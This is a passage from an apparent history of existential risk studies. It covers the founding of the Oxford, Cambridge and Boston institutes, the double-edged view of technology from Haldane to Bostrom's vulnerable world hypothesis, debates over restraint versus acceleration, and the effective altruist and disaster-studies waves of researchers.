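Bostrom began another book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest. He published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. By then the Oxford institute had wound down most of its work on enhancement and hired its first technical researchers on AI safety. Two more institutes opened during these years, both partly because of worry about intelligent machines.

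The Cambridge centre grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price described in a 2013 essay for the *New York Times*. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told Price he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up his chair at Cambridge and knew that Rees had similar concerns, so he introduced the two men. Tallinn provided the seed money, and later funders included a Templeton foundation. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had managed research programmes at the Oxford institute, became the centre's first executive director.

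The Future of Life Institute, founded in the Boston area in 2014, was independent of any university. Tallinn was again a founder, along with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and two doctoral students, Viktoriya Krakovna in statistics and Meia Chita-Tegmark in psychology. They wanted to support other people's research and reach the public more than to do research themselves. Wilczek was one of the speakers at the launch event, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. The institute's first large donation, $10 million from Elon Musk, came in January 2015 and went mainly to grants for AI safety research. Sandberg describes its conference in Puerto Rico that month as influential.

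| Institute | Founders and their fields | Host | Early money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Bostrom (philosophy) | University of Oxford | James Martin | To study big-picture questions for human civilisation |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 | Price (philosophy), Rees (cosmology), Tallinn (programming) | University of Cambridge | Tallinn | To study and reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
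| Future of Life Institute, 2014 | Tegmark and Aguirre (cosmology), Tallinn (programming), Krakovna (statistics), Chita-Tegmark (psychology) | None | Private donors, including Musk | To safeguard life and develop hopeful visions of the future |

Eight people founded the three institutes. Two were philosophers, three were cosmologists and one was a programmer, so the usual account fits six of the eight. It fits the founders far better than it fits the contributors to the 2008 book, although eight is a small number and Tallinn had studied physics before he wrote software.

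None of the three institutes had a religious sponsor when it was founded, and the early donors had made their money in technology. Calling the institutes academic is less accurate, because two belonged to universities but depended at first on private donors who already cared about the subject, and the third was not part of a university.

### Was transhumanism the first motive?

Beard and Torres argue that the first wave of existential risk studies rested on an explicitly transhumanist worldview, combined with a utilitarian wish to create as much well-being as possible. Transhumanists hoped for longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps digital minds. To achieve these, they needed biotechnology, nanotechnology and advanced AI, the same technologies that seemed most likely to kill everyone. Banning them, as Joy had suggested for the most dangerous ones, would protect humanity but rule out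 the future the transhumanists wanted. Transhumanists therefore had a reason, which other people lacked, to study how to develop these technologies safely.

Bostrom's writing supports much of this. In the abstract of the 2002 paper, he calls for a better understanding of the transition from a human to a posthuman society. When he discusses probabilities, he treats the chance of creating "a posthuman world" as if it were the chance of avoiding disaster. In his essay *Transhumanist Values*, published the next year, he describes the chance to explore posthuman ways of living as transhumanism's core value. In the 2002 paper he also considers, but leaves open, whether a smooth transition that takes eighty years would count as an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it was complete.

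The early membership supports it too. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler were all Extropians. Hughes, who wrote the chapter on millennial thinking in the 2008 book, was running the World Transhumanist Association at the time. The Oxford institute's early work on enhancement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sandberg recalls that the researchers had to produce what the European grant required while protecting some time for the questions they cared about most. By about 2010 they had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them moved on.

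The founders also described other motives. In the 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic thank Leslie for stimulating their interest in extreme risk "many years ago". Leslie became interested in the subject through the doomsday argument, which does not refer to enhanced humans. Bostrom told Ough that he had wanted "a little space" to work full-time on big-picture questions. That remark is too vague to show whether transhumanism motivated him, and he made it some twenty years after the event.

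Rees gave a cosmologist's reason in his foreword to the same book. Like Parfit, he pointed to the length of the future, and he added that this is the first century in which one species can determine the planet's fate. He expected our descendants to change and wrote that a posthuman era might be only centuries away, but he mentioned this as another uncertainty, not as a goal. He admitted that he used to think such speculations were for academics' spare moments.

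The field's reasoning does not depend on transhumanism either. If the 2002 paper never mentioned posthumans, the bangs would remain, and Sagan's 500 trillion future people, ordinary humans on Earth, would still make extinction an enormous loss. But the paper would lose its reason for treating a permanent halt in technology as a catastrophe in itself. Beard and Torres think this part of the early programme did harm, since few people share its goals and many would dismiss the whole field as absurd because of them.

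Transhumanism is therefore a good explanation of why the Oxford group took nanotechnology and superintelligence seriously years before most academics did. It explains the other two institutes less directly, and Beard and Torres themselves connect those with the later growth of effective altruism, the movement to find how to do the most good. Transhumanism still had some influence on both institutes through Tallinn, who co-founded them and had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. Yudkowsky had first argued about the subject on the Extropians' email list.

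## The shared view that technology both helps and endangers, 1923 to 2026

The Oxford transhumanists wanted the technologies they feared most. Scientists with no interest in posthumans had held a similarly mixed view of technology since the 1920s. Few other views are as widely shared among the field's founders, but people who hold it have reached opposite conclusions about policy, ranging from giving up whole lines of research to developing technology as fast as possible.

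### Neither neutral nor bad

The view holds that the same knowledge gives people both large benefits and large dangers, and that nobody can fully separate them. For example, in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Farmers use it for fertiliser, and by common estimates nearly half the people now alive depend on food grown with it. Ammonia made this way also supplied Germany's explosives factories in the First World War, after a British blockade had cut off imported nitrates. A government can inspect factories and restrict sales, but the chemistry that makes fertiliser can still be used to make explosives.

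On the double-edged view, technology can do harm even when people use it with good intentions. Drivers warm the climate without wishing anyone harm, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb poisoned a fishing crew because they had misunderstood how lithium would behave. People often confuse this view with the idea that technology is neutral, which a papal encyclical of 2026 rejects. If a tool did good or harm only according to who used it, well-meaning people could use any invention safely. The double-edged view also differs from the view that technology is bad on balance, which would make giving up a technology welcome. People who hold the double-edged view regard the benefits given up as a real loss, even when the danger justifies giving them up.

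How easily a technology's benefits can be separated from its dangers varies. Spectacles have done almost no harm. Even nerve gas, which seems purely harmful, came from useful research, since the chemist who discovered the first modern nerve agents in the 1930s was looking for insecticides. The important question for policy is how many inventions resemble ammonia, which is used to make both fertilizer and explosives.

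### Haldane and Russell

Novelists worried that science could be dangerous before scientists did. Beard and Torres trace the fear of science going wrong back to at least *Frankenstein*, and they quote a character in an early Jules Verne novel who expects a huge boiler to blow up the Earth.

*Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) is a slightly expanded version of a talk that the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave in February 1923 to the Heretics, a Cambridge society of religious sceptics. He began with two memories. In the first, from a battle in 1915, the shell smoke looked more like the protagonist than the few small men beneath it. In the second, he was in India watching a new star, and he wondered whether the inhabitants of some distant world had blown up their world in an experiment with radioactivity. Nineteen years after the talk, physicists at Berkeley asked whether they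 might do the same.

Haldane expected cheap wind power, synthetic food and much less disease. He also thought that progress in transport and communication would indefinitely increase "man's powers for good and evil". He saw little chance of stopping research, because capitalists protected scientists for the profits they brought, rival nations wanted the advantages of research, and even the Labour Party had put it in its programme.

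Haldane considered the objection that humanity armed with science is like a baby with matches. He answered that greater power forces people to change their morals. Patriotism, he wrote, does limited damage among people with primitive weapons but can devastate a continent with modern ones. Once people understood hygiene, doing nothing in an epidemic stopped being a religious virtue and became an offence. Idealists had for centuries urged the nations to unite, without success, until chemists and engineers pushed them into the League of Nations by making war unbearable. He thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority.

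The weakness of this argument is that people must survive to learn the lesson. Haldane admitted that a war might wreck the chance of a world government, but he thought humanity would get another in a couple of thousand years, which a geologist would consider negligible. He was relying on trial and error, and Bostrom later pointed out that this cannot work for extinction. At the end Haldane wrote that nobody could tell whether people would survive their new powers.

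Haldane was hostile to religion and wrote that there could be no truce between it and science, but he called the use of the powers science gives people "essentially a question for religion and aesthetic". He described the danger in naturalistic terms, but he did not think science could determine what people should do about it.

Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that his long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is scarce. People likewise have instincts for rivalry that suited weaker weapons. He thought nations had used the increased productivity from science first to support larger populations, then for comfort and finally for war.

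Russell came close to the neutral view when he wrote that science helps the holders of power achieve their purposes, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. But he also argued that inventions change who holds power. Before the telegraph and the railway, a distant governor could ignore the capital. These inventions, along with cheap newspapers, concentrated power by letting a few people at the centre direct both troops and opinion, so they were not neutral even if individual uses of them were.

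Russell's solution was bleak. He imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence, but noted that the physiologists would already have to be kind to want to do it. He saw only one solid hope, that a single group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually turn its rule into an orderly government. He expected this government to be cruel at first, and hoped it would make what he called subject races have fewer children. In his last sentence he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

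### Von Neumann on a planet that is too small

In 1955 the magazine *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to describe the country in 1980. According to The Free Press, the series was called "The Fabulous Future", and one article, by John von Neumann, was less optimistic than the rest. Von Neumann had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission.

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe because it had room to spread. Faster machines and communications mostly let people do things over larger areas, and larger states could accommodate the resulting tensions. This could not continue once the effects of technology extended across the whole Earth. His most striking example was the climate. He thought that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that engineers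 would soon be able to melt ice fields by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over them. Changing the climate might benefit one country and ruin another, and the same knowledge could be used in a climatic war.

He called technology "neutral all through", yet he also wrote that its danger is intrinsic. These statements are compatible because technology gives anyone control for any purpose, and the danger grows with the amount of control, whatever the purpose. The most useful techniques can therefore also be the most destabilising. This is the strongest form of the view that technology both helps and endangers, because the benefit and the danger rise together.

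Von Neumann gave three reasons why banning particular technologies would fail. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only about five years. Whoever broke the ban would gain a military advantage, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority able to provide that would already have solved the world's political problems. Finally, people in an industrial civilisation would not accept such a ban unless the disasters they feared had already happened.

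In the passage reproduced in the forum post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, von Neumann recommended a long sequence of small, correct decisions. At the end of the essay, he wrote that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and named only the qualities people would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

His forecasts were uneven. Energy did not become nearly free, and nobody controls the climate, though people have continued to warm it. His case against bans also has a mixed record. In 1977 governments agreed on a treaty against hostile modification of the environment, including the climatic warfare he feared, though they may have found such warfare easy to give up because it barely worked.

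### Drexler's assemblers and Joy's alarm

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build things by putting atoms and molecules in place. They could repair cells and make almost any product cheaply. To make enough of them, engineers would have them copy themselves. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, one assembler becomes about 69 billion after 36 doublings, in ten hours. The copying that makes the goods cheap also creates the danger, because an assembler that could live on ordinary organic matter might escape and consume the biosphere. This outcome became known as "grey goo".

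Drexler thought that a country which stopped the research would only hand the lead to others. He proposed sealed laboratories, assemblers that could not function outside them, and "active shields", a kind of immune system made of small machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought such assemblers were impossible. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory does not need free-living machines that copy themselves, and that nobody would have a good reason to build them. If they were right, designers can remove much of the danger of accidents and keep most of the benefit, though a malicious designer could still build machines that copy themselves. Nanotechnology had been the best example of a technology whose benefits and dangers cannot be separated, but on this argument it is a poor one.

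Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up these fears in his *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000). He dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and gave him part of a forthcoming book. In it Joy read a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines until they could no longer switch them off. He found its reasoning partly convincing, then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought technology was bad, but Joy insisted that he himself was no Luddite and that industry had immeasurably improved people's lives.

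Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or individuals could do enormous harm. A robot or an engineered organism may also copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also saw that nobody has to decide to take the risk, because each small advance towards curing a disease or extending life makes sense on its own, and together they add up to great power and great danger. Forty years earlier, Norbert Wiener had warned that a machine might do exactly what its owners asked. Joy also feared what people would ask for.

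These writers argued without religious premises, which fits the usual account of the field's origins, but their professions fit it less well. Russell was a philosopher, Joy a computer scientist, and von Neumann a founder of computing, while Haldane was a biochemist and Drexler an engineer.

### Balls from an urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) illustrates the view that technology both helps and endangers with a metaphor in which humanity draws balls from a giant urn of possible inventions. Most have been white (beneficial), and many have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

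He illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who first thought of the chain reaction, could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on physics would have made people wonder why. Governments could have confiscated batteries and glass, but only after many cities had been destroyed. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument, even a collapse of civilization would not end the danger, because the survivors' descendants would rediscover the method once they had glass and electricity again. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody knew that when the research began.

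The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means a loss at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

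He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A first strike that looks safe |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly damaging act | A worse form of global warming |
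| 0 | A technology that well-coordinated people would choose to use has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Type 1 depends on people who want to destroy, but the other types can arise from ordinary motives. The view that a technology's effects depend on who uses it is therefore a poor guide to most of the danger.

Small risks add up over many inventions, as they do over many years in Laplace's reasoning about comets. Suppose people make 1,000 major inventions, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is

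0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

Nobody knows the true numbers, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Bostrom acknowledges that inventions are connected, and he imagines elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that every invention carries a 1% risk, and a 90% chance that none carries any. The average risk per invention is still 0.1%, but the chance of survival is now just over 90%, because disaster is possible only in the first case.

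The simple urn model also leaves out inventions that make later ones safer, such as vaccines and better monitoring. If every hundred inventions halved the risk from each later one, the chance of survival would rise to about 82%. If every hundred instead raised that risk by a fifth, the chance of survival would fall to about 7%. Survival therefore depends less on how dangerous inventions are today than on whether protection improves faster than destructive power.

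Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, addressed the problem of measuring the catastrophic risk in Bostrom's urn of inventions. Anyone who tries this must first decide what counts as a draw, because a risk per invention is meaningless until someone specifies which inventions count. The United States alone has issued more than 12 million patents, and if each had carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, civilisation would have ended long ago. Bostrom's definition of technology also covers ideologies and institutions.

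### Giving up research or changing its order

Joy concluded that people should limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up some research altogether. He thought defences would not come in time, and he rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield able to destroy dangerous machines everywhere might also attack the biosphere. He had a precedent in biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and an international treaty banned three years later.

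Kurzweil thought these technologies were inevitable. In a reply to Joy's article, Kurzweil (2000) recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than a broad ban. He argued that a ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it, would drive the work underground and would deprive sick people of cures. Joy's own precedent, the biological weapons treaty, weakens his case, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Von Neumann had predicted such violations, writing that the value of forbidden work rewards whoever breaks the ban.

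A recent case supports Joy better. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, and the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards such cells and stopped. Restraint is much harder when a technology already earns money, but no industry depended on mirror bacteria, few laboratories could have made them, and researchers could keep most of the benefits by studying mirror molecules without making living cells.

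Bostrom agrees with part of Joy's case and supports giving up particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. He thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic, though Joy had not asked for one. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that few people would share this view.

His broader policy is differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This makes sense even if people will eventually develop every technology they can. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and the risk is 1% a year until the defence arrives, or about 10% in total. If funders bring the defence forward by eight years, the total falls to about 2%, although both technologies still arrive.

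It is hard to tell the two kinds apart in advance. Biologists learn to make vaccines by studying dangerous viruses, and machines that synthesise DNA can be used for medicine or to build a pathogen. Bostrom acknowledges this with his elastic bands, and he calls the policy a difficult strategic task. Some cases are fairly clear, however, such as earlier detection of epidemics. Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field for apparently accepting technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide. Bostrom's policy does not depend on that belief, but people who hold it will look for ways to protect against a technology and rarely ask whether it should exist.

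Changing the order does not help against a danger for which no good defence ever arrives. For such dangers, Bostrom considers worldwide policing and government. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, computers watch for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would also be dangerous, since a tyrant could use it to prevent any rebellion, which might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about such downsides because, he says, people already know them. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical reply, points out that he argues for surveillance only conditionally, since the strength of his case depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

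### Going faster

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a policy he called d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He wanted people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters, germ-killing light, early warning of epidemics, software mathematically proven to be secure, and better ways to identify false information. This resembles Bostrom's policy, but Buterin chose defences that work without a powerful central authority. He argued that where defence is easy, people can live safely without a ruler to protect them. People who fear catastrophe and people who fear tyranny can therefore work together on these technologies.

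A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender, and air filters would not stop a superintelligent machine. Buterin acknowledged the second problem in January 2025, when he wrote that faster defence might not be enough if very powerful AI was only a few years away. He suggested preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. International bodies would have to authorise the chips regularly, which would partly bring back the central control he had hoped to avoid.

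Accelerationists deny that restraint is safer. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed and wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. A better argument for speed rests on the view that technology both helps and endangers, which Andreessen hardly accepts. People already face pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids, and slower progress would leave them exposed for longer before protective technology arrives. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell built a model in which faster growth can lower the total risk, partly because richer societies spend more on safety.

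Suppose the existing risk of disaster is 0.2% a year and ends once protective technology arrives. Waiting 100 years then carries a risk of about 18%, and waiting 50 years about 9.5%. But a hurried transition may be more dangerous. If a slow transition adds a 5% chance of disaster and a fast one adds 15%, the total risk is about 22% for the slow route and 23% for the fast one, so speed no longer reduces the risk. Accelerationists therefore need to show that haste adds little to the danger of the transition. For asteroids and ordinary diseases, they may well be right. For AI, the danger comes mainly from the transition, and a few extra years allow more tests of whether people can control the machines.

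### People who warn about AI and build it

Several people who build AI openly say that it could both help and endanger humanity. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things would go really badly at 25%. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that people were about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it was unclear whether their institutions were mature enough for it. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20% in February 2025, while his company xAI was training large models. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge and Boston institutes, had invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

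Critics suspect that AI developers issue such warnings to make their products seem powerful, or to obtain rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Both motives are possible, but some of the warnings came before the developers had anything to sell. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

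People who build a dangerous machine may also fear it. If they believe that somebody will build it anyway, they may sincerely think it safer to get there first and do it carefully, so their investments are poor evidence that they are lying about the danger. But they may be sincere and still be wrong. Each company that joins the race gives the others more reason to hurry, and people with billions of dollars at stake may find the argument easier to believe than they should.

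When people who develop a technology warn that it is dangerous, their sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than their words. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. A company gives similar evidence when it supports strict limits on its own work, particularly if its rivals would gain. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project physicists had justified building the bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany would get it first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat, later a co-founder of Pugwash, had left in 1944, when he learned that the Germans had no serious bomb programme. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project on moral grounds.

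## Who joined the field and what they believe, 2009 to 2026

The institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Boston began with a few people. The researchers who joined them brought new reasons for caring about catastrophe. Many came through a movement about charitable giving, and others came from the study of disasters, the environment and public policy.

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first was the transhumanist circle around Nick Bostrom, the second came from effective altruism, and the third came from neighbouring sciences. They don't claim that one wave replaced another, and many researchers belong to more than one. Sundaram and Mani tell the same history but put Bostrom's early papers in the second wave, so the boundaries are evidently loose. Beard and Torres also present the third wave somewhat favourably. Beard works at the Cambridge centre, which produced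 much of that wave, and Torres contributed to it.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, took shape after the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord drew on the work of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer. Singer had argued that our duty to help a stranger 10,000 miles away is as strong as our duty to save someone drowning in front of us. At first the movement mostly looked for cheap ways to fight malaria and other diseases of poverty.

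Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable each problem is. These criteria led many of them to focus on extinction. They reasoned that if future people count as much as present ones, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet, the long-term future is enormously important. Few academics or governments were working on it, and preventing extinction seemed a practical way to affect it. Nick Beckstead developed this position, which became known as longtermism, in his doctoral thesis.

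The same tests influenced which dangers the movement funded work on. A problem can be very important and still score badly if thousands of people already work on it. Effective altruists therefore prioritised work on AI and engineered pandemics over work on climate change and nuclear war, though they did not necessarily think AI and pandemics were the most likely causes of catastrophe.

The reasoning relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If 500 trillion people could still be born, as Carl Sagan calculated, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 500 million lives. The same arithmetic leads to a problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to create an immense amount of happiness if you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying, but if the promise is large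 enough, even a tiny chance that it is true outweighs the loss of the wallet. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century is far larger than the mugger's probability. But the amount by which a particular grant reduces that risk may be just as tiny, and nobody can check whether it is one in a million or zero.

Effective altruism also changed the field's definitions. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition can include a worldwide tyranny that later falls, which Bostrom's requirement of permanence excludes. It also doesn't mention posthumans or technology. Some effective altruists prioritized "s-risks", the risks of futures that might be worse than extinction because they contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

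Effective altruism's largest contribution to the field was probably money. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. Its founders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Beard and Torres, describing the field up to 2020, thought that a large portion of its scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions, but they gave no count.

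In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and his foundation had committed more than $100 million in grants, mostly to longtermist projects. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Responses to the movement's own survey fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, although some people may have skipped the survey without leaving the movement.

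### Scholars of disasters and the environment

Earlier researchers had usually traced a chain from one cause to one catastrophe, such as from nuclear war through soot to famine. Researchers in the third wave also asked why a society could not withstand the shock. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who worked on disaster law in Copenhagen, applied the distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure that disaster researchers already used. In a supereruption, the volcano is the hazard, dependence on harvests is a vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight over the world's farmland is the exposure that connects the two. A modest hazard could therefore ruin a fragile civilisation, and removing one large hazard might leave it nearly as fragile as before.

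A Cambridge group led by Shahar Avin proposed a similar scheme the same year. They classified catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody prevents it. A regional famine, for example, becomes a global threat only if something spreads it. The six authors were a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a geneticist, a conservation biologist and the cosmologist Martin Rees, and only two came from the disciplines usually credited with founding the field.

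The lawyer and policy researcher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, involve impressive technology and fit neatly into one discipline. She called soil erosion, freshwater shortages and overpopulation "unsexy" because they build up slowly and nobody in particular is responsible for them. Kuhlemann also rejected the reason the first two waves of researchers gave for singling out extinction. She thought extinction would be bad because of what happens to living people, not because future people would never exist. Her view is close to the ranking Parfit rejected, in which a war that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone.

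The third wave made the field more realistic about how societies collapse, but also somewhat less focused. If everything that weakens civilisation counts as part of existential risk, it is hard to say how the field differs from the study of disasters in general.

### A criticism from inside the institutes

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, the kind of utilitarianism that counts the happiness of additional people, and strong longtermism. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. Cremer and Kemp accepted that few authors hold all three beliefs in full, but found the combination in the field's most cited papers and nearly all its popular books.

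They argued that hardly anyone else thinks this way. In a survey they cited, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The field's researchers were concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich people paid for much of their work.

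Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unusual belief can be true, but they worried about who decides which risks are worth taking. Ord, for example, considered AI the largest existential risk of the century, yet recommended research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense to someone who thinks humanity needs advanced AI to fulfil its potential, but someone without that ambition might choose not to build it. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, and they wanted citizens to deliberate about policy.

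The example is now weaker evidence about the outlook. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which a transhumanist founded to speed up AI, now campaigns to halt its development, so people with techno-utopian hopes can evidently conclude that humanity should wait.

Ord had given other reasons to protect humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), including duties between generations and the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp replied that these reasons explain why extinction would be bad but don't support strong longtermism. In a 2023 paper, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who both had ties to Oxford's institutes, made a case for preventing catastrophe without relying on longtermism. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention, even if a government counts only its living citizens. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a programme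 cuts the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 340,000 of 340 million Americans. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume, the programme is worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone.

That is a good reply about extinction, since people can accept it without wanting a posthuman future. It doesn't justify treating a contented humanity that stops inventing things as an existential catastrophe, so Cremer and Kemp's criticism still holds there.

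### What 3,437 documents can show

Kemp also co-wrote the largest study of the field's output, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). The study searched the open database OpenAlex on 3 July 2024 for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437, though some were irrelevant, such as papers about the existential risk to an industry or a patient.

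They then grouped documents that cite the same works. Sharing a widely cited reference is weak evidence that two papers are related, so they divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times it is cited in the whole collection. A shared reference with 50 citations adds 0.02 to the connection between two papers, and one with two citations adds 0.5. About half the documents had too little in common with the rest to join the main network. After discarding irrelevant groups, the researchers had 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four cover specific dangers: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. The other six cover the field's founding texts, transhumanism, how people reason about risk, how they manage it, how governments and international bodies should respond, and how to feed people after a global disaster.

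The field's output grew roughly 23% a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. The transhumanism cluster persists partly because its authors write about extinction and AI, and partly because early researchers such as Bostrom were transhumanists. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own because its specialists had their own literature long before anyone used the terms "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk".

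Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific. Jehn and colleagues used software to infer gender from first names, a method that can misclassify individuals but is probably adequate for a gap this large. Men made up about 85% of authors in the cluster on resilience and food security, where a small group writes most of the papers.

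These figures support Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who does the research, but citation counts don't measure researchers' beliefs, such as whether they are utilitarians or religious. The search also missed most technical AI safety research, which researchers often post on forums instead of publishing in journals, and any study of nuclear winter or pandemics that doesn't use the two search phrases.

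### Is the field more secular than its parent disciplines?

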